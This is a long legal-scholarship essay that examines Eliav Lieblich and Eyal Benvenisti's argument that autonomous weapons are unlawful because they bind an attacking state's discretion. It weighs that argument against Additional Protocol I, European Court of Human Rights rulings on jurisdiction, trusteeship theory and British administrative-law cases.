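# Eliav Lieblich's administrative-law account of the law of armed conflict

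## The argument and the law it draws on

The administrative-law account of the law of armed conflict is a theory about what a state at war owes to the people it attacks. Its authors, Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, are Israeli scholars of international law. They hold that such a state exercises executive power over individual foreigners, much as a government department exercises it over citizens, and that it therefore owes those foreigners duties familiar from administrative law. The chief one is the duty to consider each case. (The law of armed conflict is the body of international rules on the conduct of war; many writers call it international humanitarian law.)

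Lieblich and Benvenisti built the theory to answer a question about autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. International law has no agreed definition of them. The standard example, as Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, describe it, is a drone that loiters over a battlefield, identifies targets by means of an algorithm and fires missiles at them. People designed the drone and people sent it there, but nobody decides on the particular strike. Lieblich and Benvenisti conclude that the use of such a weapon is unlawful, even if it hits only targets that a human soldier could lawfully have hit. They reach that conclusion in four steps:

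1. Modern war is an exercise of executive power by a state over individuals.
2. A state must use executive power with discretion. An official with discretion has the power, and also the duty, to decide each case on its facts within the limits of the law.
3. An autonomous weapon binds discretion in advance. Its programming fixes how it will treat the people it encounters, and no one considers them individually when the moment comes.
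4. Leaving the final decision to attack to such a weapon is therefore unlawful, for as long as machines lack true discretion.

None of these steps involves the weapon's accuracy, which sets the argument apart from most legal writing on the subject. The conclusion might not apply to a machine capable of metacognition, the ability to examine and revise one's own way of deciding.

### The authors and their texts

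Lieblich taught at the Radzyner Law School in Herzliya when he and Benvenisti developed the argument, and he joined the law faculty of Tel Aviv University in 2016. Benvenisti is emeritus Whewell Professor of International Law at Cambridge and now directs a research centre at Tel Aviv University. In 2013 he published a theory of sovereignty as trusteeship, under which states must consider the interests of affected foreigners, and the argument about weapons relies on that theory. He and Lieblich later wrote a book on military occupation, the clearest case of a foreign army governing civilians.

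The earliest text is a working paper from September 2014, *An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Lieblich and Benvenisti 2014). Lieblich and Benvenisti expected advanced militaries to deploy autonomous weapons almost exclusively in failing states or territories, against armed groups that answer to no one and among civilians whom no government protects. They based their argument on this kind of war, writing that the principles of administrative law applied "mainly" there. The two principles they named were the duty to exercise discretion before acting and the right to due process.

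Lieblich, again with Benvenisti, then published a Hebrew article, *Robot Warfare and the Problem of Bound Discretion* (2016), in Tel Aviv University's law review. The later argument depends on the idea of bound discretion, which is discretion that someone has fixed in advance, so that nobody considers the individual case. English lawyers call such discretion "fettered".

Lieblich presented the argument to diplomats in Geneva on 14 April 2016, at a meeting of experts that states had convened under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. The programme from UNODA (2016), the United Nations disarmament office, lists him on that morning's panel on human rights and ethics. The paper he read there, Lieblich (2016), *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, goes through all four steps in a few pages. The long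 version, Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, came out in August as a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume. It opens with a directive that the US Department of Defense issued in late 2012, which required weapons to leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but allowed senior officials to approve exceptions. Lieblich and Benvenisti read the directive as a temporary moratorium, and as a sign that the Pentagon thought autonomous weapons were a realistic prospect.

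The claim broadened between 2014 and 2016. The working paper concerned civilians in asymmetric wars, those between a state and a much weaker non-state opponent. In the abstract of the chapter, Benvenisti and Lieblich still call the problem especially acute in such wars, but they add that it "arguably" arises against enemy combatants too. The Geneva paper has a whole section on combatants but concludes only that the duty to exercise discretion "might" extend to them.

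The extension matters because of a point raised by defenders of autonomous weapons. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher 2013) disputed Human Rights Watch's call for a ban, and Lieblich cites it for the view that a weapon should be banned only if its use would be unlawful in all circumstances. An argument that covers only civilians in failed states would leave many lawful uses, such as attacks on a tank column in an empty desert or warships on the open sea. The chapter's subtitle calls autonomous weapons unlawful without qualification, which requires some duty towards the crews of those tanks and ships. The chapter argues that there is such a duty, but much less confidently than it argues about civilians.

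### What the law of armed conflict requires of an attacker

Three rules govern the choice of targets. Their main written source is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition store on the edge of a village.

The first rule, distinction, is in Article 48. It requires a belligerent (a party to an armed conflict) to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. Under Articles 51 and 52, the commander may aim an attack only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and at objects that make an effective contribution to military action, so he or she may target the ammunition store but not the houses next to it. Under Article 41, a combatant who surrenders or is helpless because of wounds is *hors de combat*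 ("out of the fight") and is no longer a lawful target.

The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Because the rule compares expectations, an attack that kills many people in a village can still satisfy it if the commander had good reason to think the village was empty.

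The third rule, precautions in attack, concerns the commander's conduct before and during the strike. Article 57(1) imposes a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. More specifically, the commander must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military (Article 57(2)(a)(i)), must choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive (Article 57(2)(b)). Lieblich argues that constant care should be interpreted as a duty to exercise discretion.

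Shany and Shereshevsky observe that most legal writing about autonomous weapons asks whether a machine could accurately apply the rules of distinction and proportionality. Their own objection to the weapons draws on the fact that the law forbids some attacks but does not require the ones it permits. A commander does not have to destroy an ammunition store merely because it is a lawful target. Lieblich and Benvenisti start instead from the claim that a state at war governs the people it attacks, and they interpret the duty of constant care in that light. The permission to attack also fits their account, because it leaves someone to decide whether to use a power, and administrative law routinely deals with such decisions.

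### What administrative law requires of an official

Administrative law governs how public authorities use the powers that legislation gives them. For example, a statute might say that a city's licensing officer "may" withdraw the licence of a taxi driver who is unfit to carry passengers. The statute sets the outer limits of this power, so the officer cannot withdraw a licence because of how the driver votes. Within those limits the officer has discretion, which comes with duties. Lieblich describes the core of these duties as an obligation to consider each decision in light of the purpose of the authorising rule and the rights and interests of those affected, in the specific circumstances.

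Now suppose the officer draws up a list of offences and, without reading any file, withdraws the licence of every driver whose name appears beside one of them. A court can set such a decision aside even if the driver was dangerous and a careful officer would also have withdrawn the licence, because the court examines whether the officer decided the case at all. The driver usually gets a fresh decision, which may well have the same result.

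Lieblich and Benvenisti want to carry this separation of the decision from its outcome over to war. A strike could then hit a lawful target, cause no excessive harm and still be unlawful because nobody had considered it. But a taxi driver can put his side of the story and go to court afterwards, while nobody proposes to give the target of a strike a hearing. By 2016 Lieblich and Benvenisti had changed their emphasis accordingly. The 2014 abstract put due process next to discretion, whereas the chapter's abstract names only discretion, the duty that an attacker could perform alone and in the time available.

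### Results against dignity

Lieblich and Benvenisti turned to administrative law because they thought the debate on autonomous weapons had stalled. Both sides of that debate were present in Geneva. *Out from the shadows* (Acheson 2016), a report in a bulletin sympathetic to a ban, records the American delegation's view that adherence to ethical norms depends less on the nature of a technology than on how humans use it. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who sat on Lieblich's panel, objected that targeting by autonomous weapons reduces human beings to zeroes and ones in a computer.

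Those who judge autonomous weapons by their results ask whether the weapons would protect the people whom the law of armed conflict is meant to protect. If so, they see no reason for a ban and good reason to encourage development, since human soldiers are frightened, prejudiced, sometimes sadistic, and prone to mistakes. Many opponents accept this test but argue that machines will not be able to handle distinction and proportionality in the foreseeable future, and that using them would remove compassion from the battlefield along with cruelty. Lieblich thinks this debate cannot end, because defenders can respond to any defect in today's machines by imagining a better machine, and can counter any example of a merciful soldier with one of a murderous soldier.

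Kevin Jon Heller (2023), a professor of international law at Copenhagen, takes the optimistic view. He surveys psychological research on how bias, emotion and exhaustion distort human decisions in combat, and concludes that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than soldiers ever have. Opponents who object only that machines are inaccurate are open to this reply. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer warn supporters of a ban that if the weapons are objectionable because they cannot tell civilians from combatants, the weapons become acceptable once people believe that they can.

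Still, the case from results need not rest on supposition. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, a reply to his critics, Heller (2025) concedes that nobody can know what the technology will do in ten years. He argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if it shows that the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers would. He expects weapons to meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but in close fighting in dense cities it may take decades or never happen. Evidence could settle a dispute in this form, one situation at a time, so "stalled" seems to me too strong a word for it. But such a dispute cannot produce the objection in principle that Lieblich was looking for.

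People who object to autonomous weapons in principle would do so even if the weapons worked perfectly, and they usually appeal to human dignity. *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity*, a 2018 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, cites the view of Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn that letting a programmed machine "decide" to kill a human abandons the concept of human dignity altogether. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, objects on grounds of justice, which he thinks depends on human reason and cannot be handed over to an automated process.

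If autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers, someone who still objects to them has to say that more deaths caused by humans are preferable to fewer caused by machines. Heller calls this position ethically problematic, and Lieblich, who does not want to defend the weapons, raises the same problem.

One way to ease this difficulty is to stop treating the dignity objection as absolute, as Shany and Shereshevsky do. They argue that autonomous weapons take away dignity by removing choice. They retell George Orwell's story of seeing a half-dressed enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War, running along a trench and holding up his trousers, and not feeling like shooting him. The law allowed the shot, and a weapon programmed to use all the force the law allows would have taken it. Yet they accept that other considerations could override their objection, particularly if autonomous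 weapons reduced suffering considerably. On their account, dignity means that the weapons need better results to be justified, but it does not rule them out. This position is easier to believe than the absolute version, but it gives up the claim that the weapons are wrong whatever their record.

Lieblich's other, more fundamental objection to the dignity camp is that its members appeal to dignity, justice and due process without explaining why such standards apply in war at all. Asaro describes due process as a right to question the rules and their application, and to appeal to informed human rationality. Artillery crews have never offered that right to the people they shell. If its absence does not make artillery unlawful, opponents of autonomous weapons need a reason, beyond the word "dignity", why it should count against those weapons.

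Lieblich presents the administrative approach as a middle way between the camps. Shany and Shereshevsky class it among the dignity arguments that make human reflection a condition of justified killing. Both descriptions are partly right, because Lieblich defends discretion as a form of respect for the individual and as a way of making better decisions in the long run. If machines one day made better long-run decisions too, only the argument from respect would remain, and its defenders would have to address whether respect justifies the extra deaths that result from leaving decisions to humans. The middle way does better on due process. Officials owe consideration to the people they govern, so if an attacking state governs the people it targets, it owes them consideration too. But it is far from obvious that the state governs them, since they live in another country and some of them are fighting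 against it.

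## First step: showing that a state at war governs the people it attacks

Lieblich concedes that for much of the history of the law of armed conflict, lawyers would have found it odd to say that a state governs its enemies. His example of the older view is the Lieber Code, the instructions that the United States issued to its armies in 1863, during the Civil War. Under Article 21, every citizen of a hostile country is an enemy, as one of the people who make up the hostile state, and is therefore subject to the hardships of the war. War on this view is a violent contest between two collectives. An army that shells a town is fighting the state to which the town belongs, and it has no separate relationship with a baker whose shop burns down. Under Article 22, the army should spare unarmed citizens as far as the war allows, but it doesn't owe the baker a decision on his case. Lieblich accepts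 that if war is still like this, nobody has reason to judge a weapon by standards of justice or due process.

Lieblich thinks that the collective view was perhaps tenable when most wars were between states of similar strength, but that most wars are now asymmetric. When civilians have no government to protect them, the attacker decides what happens to them and may be the only party able to protect them. He infers that the attacker owes them "diagonal" duties, which a state owes directly to individuals of another country. The term contrasts these with horizontal duties between states and vertical duties from a state to its own citizens.

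The inference has a weak point, because a kidnapper also decides what happens to his victim, and nobody calls him a public authority. Administrative law applies to officials because they claim a legal right to act as they do. An attacking state also claims such a right, since its pilots drop bombs on government orders and under rules that permit the killing. But it doesn't demand obedience from the villagers below, whereas a government normally demands it from the people it governs. "Governs" fits an army that runs checkpoints and detains suspects much better than it fits an air force.

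The inference also depends on the kind of war. Ukraine has a functioning government that protects its civilians, so the gap that Lieblich describes either does not exist there or takes a different form. To cover wars between states, he needs an argument that does not depend on the other side's weakness.

### Control over people under fire

Part of that support comes from human rights law. The European Convention on Human Rights binds a state towards people within its "jurisdiction". These are normally the people on its own territory, but they also include people abroad if the state has effective control of the area or its agents exercise authority and control over them. Lieblich argues that this widening idea of control can trigger duties even before an attacker holds the territory. He cites *Al-Skeini v. United Kingdom* (2011), in which the European Court of Human Rights applied the Convention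 to Iraqi civilians who died during British security operations in Basra. Britain had by then taken over some of the Iraqi government's public powers. The case therefore supports the idea that an army can govern foreigners, though it concerned an army that was already policing a city.

Ten years later, in *Judgment in the case concerning the armed conflict* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on open combat in a case that Georgia brought over its five-day war with Russia in August 2008. It held by eleven votes to six that the events of those five days fell outside Russia's jurisdiction. The majority reasoned that armies fighting over an area "in a context of chaos" do not control it. On that reasoning, a bomber crew does not govern the people it bombs, and Lieblich's first step fails at the moment of attack, where he most needs it. Many scholars disliked the ruling, and *The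 2021 ECtHR Decision in Georgia v Russia (II)* attributes the Court's arguments to extralegal considerations rather than to a sound interpretation of jurisdiction.

The Court reached a different result for Ukraine on 9 July 2025, when it held unanimously that Russia had exercised authority and control over the individuals affected by its attacks across the country (European Court of Human Rights, 2025). Khachatryan (2025), in *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, describes how the intervening states had divided. Belgium, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Spain argued that strategically planned fire across a border is itself control over persons. France and the United Kingdom wanted to require control of territory or physical custody, and the United Kingdom warned that a broader test would expose battlefield decisions to unlimited review by the Court. The judges decided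 that Russia's attacks were too extensive and too well planned to count as chaos, and that Russia had assumed a degree of responsibility for the people affected.

The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025) is the closest any court has come to Lieblich's view of war, but it may not apply to the wars he had in mind. The judgment's official summary describes attacks that Russia carried out with the intention and effect of "assuming authority and control" over areas, infrastructure and people. That description fits an invader that wants to rule the country, but does not obviously fit a state that bombs a militia in a failed state and hopes to leave as soon as it can.

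Khachatryan thinks the judgment closes the loophole left by the Georgian case. That seems too hopeful, because three months later a smaller chamber of the European Court of Human Rights used the loophole again in *Case of Storimans-Verhulst and Others v. Russia* (2025). The case concerned the death of a photojournalist and injuries to colleagues in the 2008 war. The chamber held that Russia had no jurisdiction during the five days of fighting, but found it at fault for failing to investigate effectively. The *Storimans-Verhulst* judgment became final in January 2026.

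The argument over jurisdiction abroad continues in litigation against Azerbaijan. *ECHR rules in case of beheaded Armenian soldier* reports that in June 2026 the Court awarded compensation to the relatives of an Armenian soldier killed in the hostilities of April 2016. Azerbaijan has appealed in what appears to be the same case, and a lawyer quoted in PAN.am's *Azerbaijan appeals ECHR ruling in Major Toroyan case* expects it may contest the Court's approach to jurisdiction abroad.

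Even if Lieblich fully won the argument about control, he would get less than he wants. The United States and Israel are not parties to the Convention. Where it does apply, the Court interprets the right to life consistently with the law of armed conflict and asks whether the attacker took all feasible precautions, which that law already requires. Lieblich suggests that administrative law could help define an "arbitrary" killing in war, but the Court did not take that further step in the Ukrainian case.

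### Governing an army or governing its victims

For the statement that war is a form of governance, Lieblich cites *War is Governance* (2014), which his co-author Benvenisti wrote with Amichai Cohen, another Israeli international lawyer. Benvenisti and Cohen ask why enemies who are trying to destroy each other would agree to rules at all. They doubt that morality is the main reason, since generals and officials dominated the drafting and gave priority to military necessity. They also don't think fear of retaliation explains enough, because an army in battle can seldom tell the enemy's mistakes from deliberate violations, and a side close to defeat has little reason to hold back.

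Their own explanation is that each government needs the rules to control its army. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who has other interests and is hard to watch. Voters delegate war to politicians, politicians to commanders, and commanders to soldiers. A soldier wants to survive the next assault, while his government will eventually have to make peace with the people he is shooting at. Control sometimes fails at the top, as it did in 1982, when the Israeli prime minister learned from an American envoy that Israeli forces had entered Beirut.

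International rules help because foreigners can then report violations. Benvenisti and Cohen compare victims, neutral states and the Red Cross to fire alarms because they alert a government to what its troops are doing. This would explain why states wrote detailed rules for war on land and few for war at sea, where victims rarely survive and witnesses are scarce.

The "governance" in the article's title means a government's control over its own forces. Foreign civilians appear mainly as a source of information. Benvenisti and Cohen write that the law protects civilians "indirectly", and that moral concerns "came as an afterthought". Under their theory, there would be little need for the rules if an army always did what its government wanted, and a programmed weapon might come closer to that than any soldier.

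The law of armed conflict can serve to discipline armies and still impose duties to foreigners. Domestic administrative law also helps legislatures control officials, and a taxi driver who has lost his licence can still go to court in his own right. But he has that right because the licensing officer owes him something, and Benvenisti and Cohen do not show that an army owes anything to a foreign villager. They come closest at the end, when they ask judges to interpret the law of armed conflict in favour of "underrepresented principals", meaning the ordinary citizens whom governments and armies kept out of the drafting. Counting the foreign villager among these principals would first require showing that the attacking state must act for her as well.

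### Equal moral worth

Lieblich says his theory would not oblige a state to treat enemy civilians exactly as it treats its own. The principle of equal moral worth, which he takes from the legal philosopher David Luban, sets a minimum: a state may not treat enemy civilians in ways it would never treat its own. As evidence that some states would not let autonomous weapons make decisions about their own citizens, he cites the European Union's 1995 data protection directive, which gave people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal effects based solely on automated data processing.

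The directive is weak evidence because it permitted such decisions where a statute authorised them with suitable safeguards, and it did not apply to defence or state security. The comparison with citizens also risks ruling out too much. Few governments would bomb an apartment block in their own capital to kill a militia leader if they knew that several neighbours would die, but the proportionality rule can permit this abroad. If equal moral worth forbade everything that a state would not do at home, it would forbid much of ordinary lawful warfare as well as autonomous weapons.

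Lieblich avoids this result by speaking only of a minimum. He then has to explain why that minimum includes individual consideration by a human being when the law does not include safety from foreseeable death in someone else's war. Asking what a state would do at home is not enough to explain this, because a government willing to let machines use force against its own citizens would pass the test, and the principle would not protect its enemies.

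### Sovereigns as trustees of humanity

Benvenisti's theory of sovereignty is the most ambitious support for the first step, since it would give foreigners a claim to consideration in both peace and war. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2013) begins by comparing sovereignty in the past to owning a large estate, separated from others by rivers or deserts. Sovereignty now resembles owning a small apartment in a crowded high-rise with two hundred families and no way out. What one family does affects the others, who have no say in it.

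In a summary for an online discussion, Benvenisti, in *AJIL Symposium*, gives three grounds for duties to these neighbours:

- **Self-determination.** People are supposed to have their lives in their own hands. If only citizens count in each state's decisions, foreign governments can shape a person's life without ever hearing from her.
- **Equal moral worth.** A government that treats foreigners differently from citizens must be able to justify the difference.
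- **Shared ownership of the earth.** The earth belongs to everyone, so a state that keeps others out of part of it owes them an explanation.

The resulting duties are mostly procedural. A state must consider foreigners' interests when it makes and carries out policy, and must give those affected a voice in its decisions. It must also accommodate their interests where it can do so without loss to itself, and may have to accept some loss in a catastrophe. These duties bind legislatures, executives and courts, whether or not other states reciprocate. Benvenisti finds traces of them in existing law, such as the doctrine of abuse of rights and the rights of passage through straits.

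Benvenisti also limits the theory. A state may give priority to its own citizens if it has good reasons. Trusteeship does not entitle it to intervene in another country, because the duties restrict what powerful states may do. The theory is also not a plan for redistributing wealth. In *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2015), he explains that he wants to give individuals a more effective voice against powerful foreign states, corporations and international bodies, and that global taxes would still treat poor people as objects rather than agents.

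All this fits peacetime government more naturally than war. Benvenisti (2011), an early version of the theory, deals with national policies that may affect people abroad, and the typical foreigner affected is a bystander. A state that builds a dam and the people downstream, for example, do not want to destroy each other. It is hard to deny that if a state must consider foreigners whose water supply it may reduce, it must also consider civilians it may kill in war. Enemy soldiers are a different matter, because the purpose of the policy is to defeat their efforts.

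The duties also change when applied in battle. An attacker cannot usually invite its targets to comment, so the duty to give foreigners a voice is reduced to accountability afterwards, for instance through an investigation. The duty to accommodate foreigners when the state loses nothing by doing so closely resembles Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I. Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one whose destruction would endanger civilians least. The duty to take foreign interests into account changes least, but a general staff could perhaps fulfil it when writing its rules of engagement, months before any strike. Benvenisti's theory does not also require someone to consider the people affected before each strike.

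He did mean it to cover war in some form. The research project he built on the article listed the law of armed conflict among its subjects, and its final report, CORDIS's *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, mentions work on the use of artificial intelligence in warfare. He also links trusteeship directly to discretion, noting in the 2015 essay that American courts used the idea of public trust to explain why an agency could not irrevocably bind its own discretion.

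### The critics

Christopher McCrudden, a professor of human rights law in Belfast, shares Benvenisti's belief that states have moral duties beyond their borders but doubts the grounds he gives for it. In *AJIL Symposium*, McCrudden complains that Benvenisti cites philosophers for the claim that all individuals have equal moral worth without explaining why they do. He argues that the explanation matters because what people owe each other may depend on it. Someone who thinks humans are equal because God made them in his image may draw different conclusions from someone with another reason. McCrudden also finds no historical evidence that humanity ever entrusted territory to states.

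McCrudden's other main complaint is about the scope of the duties, which Benvenisti calls minimal but which apply to every decision that may harm anyone abroad. McCrudden gives the example of the British debate on whether prisoners should vote, in which British politicians defied the European Court and may have encouraged less democratic governments to do the same. Would members of Parliament or judges have to weigh that effect? McCrudden observes that under the more usual argument, which starts from human dignity, states need only respect the human rights of people abroad.

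The objection about scope is much weaker in war, since killing someone affects her rights as directly as anything can. The narrower account that McCrudden describes would cover her without any theory of trusteeship. Lieblich also faults the dignity camp for leaving its premise unexplained, but if trusteeship rests on equal moral worth, and equal moral worth is close to dignity under another name, his account relies on the same unexplained premise. The other grounds for trusteeship, self-determination and shared ownership of the earth, help him only a little. They are reasons to let foreigners influence decisions, and a person about to be bombed has a more urgent complaint than lack of influence.

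McCrudden adds that the word "trustee" has unfortunate associations. The editors' *Introduction* to a 2015 journal issue on the theory goes further and describes trusteeship as deeply embedded in the imperialism of past centuries. In the same issue, the historian Andrew Fitzmaurice shows how European writers turned duties of fellowship and protection into grounds for conquest. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel, whom Benvenisti cites for the idea that the earth belongs to mankind, used that idea to defend settling lands whose inhabitants supposedly did not need them. In 1885 the European powers dividing Africa professed concern for the moral and material well-being of its peoples.

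Benvenisti does not dispute this history, but he replies that trusteeship was also used domestically, by English judges who limited the power of officeholders from the seventeenth century onwards. Gandhi knew what colonial trustees had done and still used the term to argue for sharing wealth with the poor. Trusteeship also does not require anyone to believe that the trustee is good. People demand an account from trustees because they cannot otherwise check on them, so Benvenisti prefers a word with a bad history to "stewardship", which would put nobody on guard. In *R2H and the Prospects For Peace*, Luban (2018) extends the theory to threats of war and likewise says that those who fear a "Trojan horse" for powerful interests misunderstand what the theory requires.

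The reply works for trade or pollution, where a state can listen to foreigners without claiming any power over them. Lieblich's version is more open to objection, because he says that the attacker exercises executive power over people in another country, as colonial governments also said of themselves. He can still separate the duty from any right to rule. The law of occupation already does this. An army that occupies a town must maintain order and look after the inhabitants, but this gives it no title to the town, and an unlawful invader has the same obligations. Lieblich's diagonal duties could likewise follow from the power that a state actually uses, and the state could not cite them to justify its presence.

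### The International Court's trustees

In a 2025 advisory opinion on states' obligations on climate change, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' principal court, used the phrase "trustees of humanity" to explain fairness between generations. It described present generations as trustees tasked with preserving dignified living conditions for future generations. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, notes that this principle of fairness creates no separate obligations and only guides the interpretation of other rules.

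Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, sees a "striking convergence" between the opinion and his own theory. He argues that the opinion rejects a purely domestic conception of sovereign responsibility, requires states to have regard for others, and develops the idea in ways he had not foreseen. He adds that his theory can explain when states' obligations concerning greenhouse gas emissions arise, which the Court left open. Another contributor to Völkerrechtsblog also reads the opinion as treating sovereignty as trusteeship, though of the "climate commons".

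The opinion gives much less support to a theory of war. Its beneficiaries are people not yet born, to whom no present state is hostile. Moreover, Jamali's *Caution and Silence* points out that the Court avoided saying whether human rights obligations apply beyond a state's borders, the question that has divided the judges in Strasbourg. The opinion is more useful to Lieblich as an example of method. The Court used an idea of trusteeship to interpret existing rules without treating the idea as a rule itself, and Lieblich wants to use administrative law in the same way to interpret the duty of constant care.

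## Second step: working out what an attacker must consider, and when

If the first step succeeds, an attacking state governs the people it attacks and so owes them the duty to consider each case, which Lieblich takes from ordinary administrative law. He infers that an authority may not bind itself in advance, because an officer who has resolved to refuse every application of a certain kind can no longer consider an unusual one. In war, the duty would apply while a commander plans an attack and again during the attack, until someone pulls the trigger.

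Lieblich gives two reasons for the rule against binding. One is respect for the individual, which officials show by considering a person's particular case instead of treating her as an instance of a type. The other is the quality of decisions. Nobody can foresee every complicated situation, so an authority that never adjusts its approach will decide badly over the long run, even if it gets some cases right. He thinks this is especially true of war, where circumstances constantly change.

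The two reasons can lead to different conclusions. Respect calls for individual consideration even when it does not change the outcome, though it is hard to say how much this is worth to someone who never learns that an officer thought about her before ordering the strike. The argument from quality is about results, and rules sometimes produce better results than case-by-case judgment. An army that forbids all strikes within 500 metres of a hospital gives up some discretion but may well kill fewer civilians than an army whose tired officers weigh every case. Whether discretion improves decisions is an empirical question, and the answer depends on who exercises it and under what conditions.

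### A grant for gas cylinders

Lieblich cites *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970) as authority for the rule against binding. It is a judgment about industrial grants by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. (Lawyers often date it 1971, after the volume of law reports.) Under the Industrial Development Act 1966, the Board of Trade "may" make grants towards new machinery, normally of 20 per cent of the cost. British Oxygen delivered gas in returnable metal cylinders that cost about £20 each, and within three years it had spent over £4 million on them. The Board had a rule against grants for items costing less than £25. The company, which would have received more than £800,000 at the normal rate, argued that the Board could not make such a rule for itself.

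The company lost on this point. Lord Reid, with whom three of the other four judges agreed, held that the Act gave the Board a real discretion and gave nobody a right to a grant. He said a ministry that has dealt with a multitude of similar applications will almost certainly have developed a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule. He accepted such rules provided that the authority still listened to anybody who had "something new to say", though it did not have to offer an oral hearing. The Board's officials had considered everything the company sent them, so the £25 rule stood. Viscount Dilhorne doubted whether an authority had to do even that. He thought it "somewhat pointless" to consider applications that were bound to fail under the policy, although people could still ask the Board to change the policy.

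*British Oxygen* therefore allows fixed rules as long as the decision-maker keeps an open mind. This matters because armies control the use of force largely through rules of engagement, a state's instructions to its forces about when and how they may fire. If Lieblich's duty prohibited all decisions made in advance, it would prohibit these instructions as well as autonomous weapons. By Lord Reid's standard, they are acceptable as long as someone can depart from them for a good reason. For example, a rule might allow soldiers to fire on any car that drives through a checkpoint without stopping. The rule leaves their discretion open if a soldier who sees that the driver is a terrified father with children in the back may hold his fire, but not if he must shoot anyway.

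The comparison with grants fails in one respect. British Oxygen presented its own arguments to the Board of Trade, whereas a villager under a flight path submits nothing and may not know that anyone has chosen the house next door as a target. Someone on the attacker's side therefore has to look for the arguments she would have made. This is a heavier duty than English law imposed on the Board, which only had to consider the arguments it received.

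The judgment also doesn't settle who must look or how late they must do it. A headquarters that takes reports from observers and can call off a strike within minutes would seem to satisfy Lord Reid, since nothing he said requires the person who fires to take a final look. Lieblich has to turn to the law of armed conflict itself for that requirement.

### Constant care and the duty to call off an attack

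Lieblich admits that the law of armed conflict does not directly refer to administrative law. He calls the duty of constant care in Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I only "reminiscent" of the duty to exercise discretion, and thinks that administrative law should inform how lawyers understand constant care. Following the political philosopher Michael Walzer, he says that attackers need an active, continuing intention not to harm civilians, rather than merely no wish to harm them.

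The article's wording gives him some support. "Constant" suggests attention that continues after planning ends, and the duty covers military operations generally, including troop movements without any shooting. But "care" usually means diligence, and people can be diligent by setting up a reliable system. A railway, for example, can take care of its passengers by fitting automatic brakes, without considering each passenger individually. So the phrase can be read to require attackers to keep paying attention throughout an operation, but it is much harder to read it as requiring them to consider each person.

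The duty in Article 57(2)(b) to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful is a firmer basis. No commander can fulfil it at the planning stage, because it concerns facts that emerge later. These facts are the military equivalent of Lord Reid's "something new". An army that made itself unable to respond to them would break the law, regardless of administrative theory.

Still, the duty to call off an attack is narrower than a duty to exercise discretion, since it applies only when going ahead would be unlawful. If a commander learns that a ceasefire will begin in an hour, Article 57(2)(b) would not require him to call off an attack on an isolated barracks. Under administrative law, an official in his position would have to ask whether using the power still served its purpose.

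Protocol I binds only the states that have joined it, which most have done, but the United States and Israel have not. It also applies mainly to wars between states, while Lieblich expects autonomous weapons to appear mostly in wars against armed groups. He therefore depends on customary law, the rules that bind states because of their general practice and their belief that the law requires it. In its 2005 study of customary law, the Red Cross concluded that both constant care and the duty to call off attacks apply in every kind of armed conflict. The study's version of the second duty requires a party to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack, which is somewhat softer than the treaty. Customary law therefore covers most of what the treaty leaves out, but a state can accept these duties as custom without accepting Lieblich's interpretation of them.

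Lieblich also uses the right to life to ground his argument in existing law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary killing, and he considers any action based on bound discretion arbitrary in itself. But the International Court of Justice said in 1996 that the law of armed conflict determines which killings in hostilities are arbitrary. If so, a killing without discretion is arbitrary only if the law of armed conflict already requires discretion, and the argument again depends on the duty of constant care.

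The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, wrote in its general comment on the right to life that developing autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raises difficult legal and ethical questions. Shany and Shereshevsky quote this comment, and Shany was a member of the committee when it was written. The committee saw a problem with such weapons beyond their accuracy, but it did not say that they violate the Covenant.

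### Enemy combatants

The duty of constant care protects civilians, so a duty to consider enemy soldiers needs another basis. Lieblich accepts that it seems strange at first for a state to owe such a duty to troops who are fighting it. He replies that a known terrorist also threatens the state, but that this threat alone does not release the state from its administrative obligations towards him.

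His main argument concerns why soldiers may kill enemy soldiers. Lawyers have traditionally answered that a combatant's status as a member of the enemy's armed forces is enough to make him a lawful target, whether he is loading a gun or asleep. The common moral explanation is that combatants are dangerous. Lieblich argues that if danger plays any part in the justification, even as a strong presumption, some "kernel of discretion" must remain for cases in which the presumption is false.

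That doesn't follow. Speed limits exist because fast driving is dangerous, yet a court can fine a driver who was speeding on an empty road. Lawmakers often apply a rule even where the reason for it is absent, because checking each case would take too much work or be too uncertain. States may have made combatants targetable by status to avoid such checks.

Lieblich also points to soldiers who are *hors de combat*, since an attacker must determine in each case whether someone has surrendered or is helpless. This is settled law, but it mostly requires a correct finding of fact. Once a soldier knows that an enemy has surrendered, he has no discretion to attack. Discretion matters most when the facts are clear and an official may lawfully decide either way.

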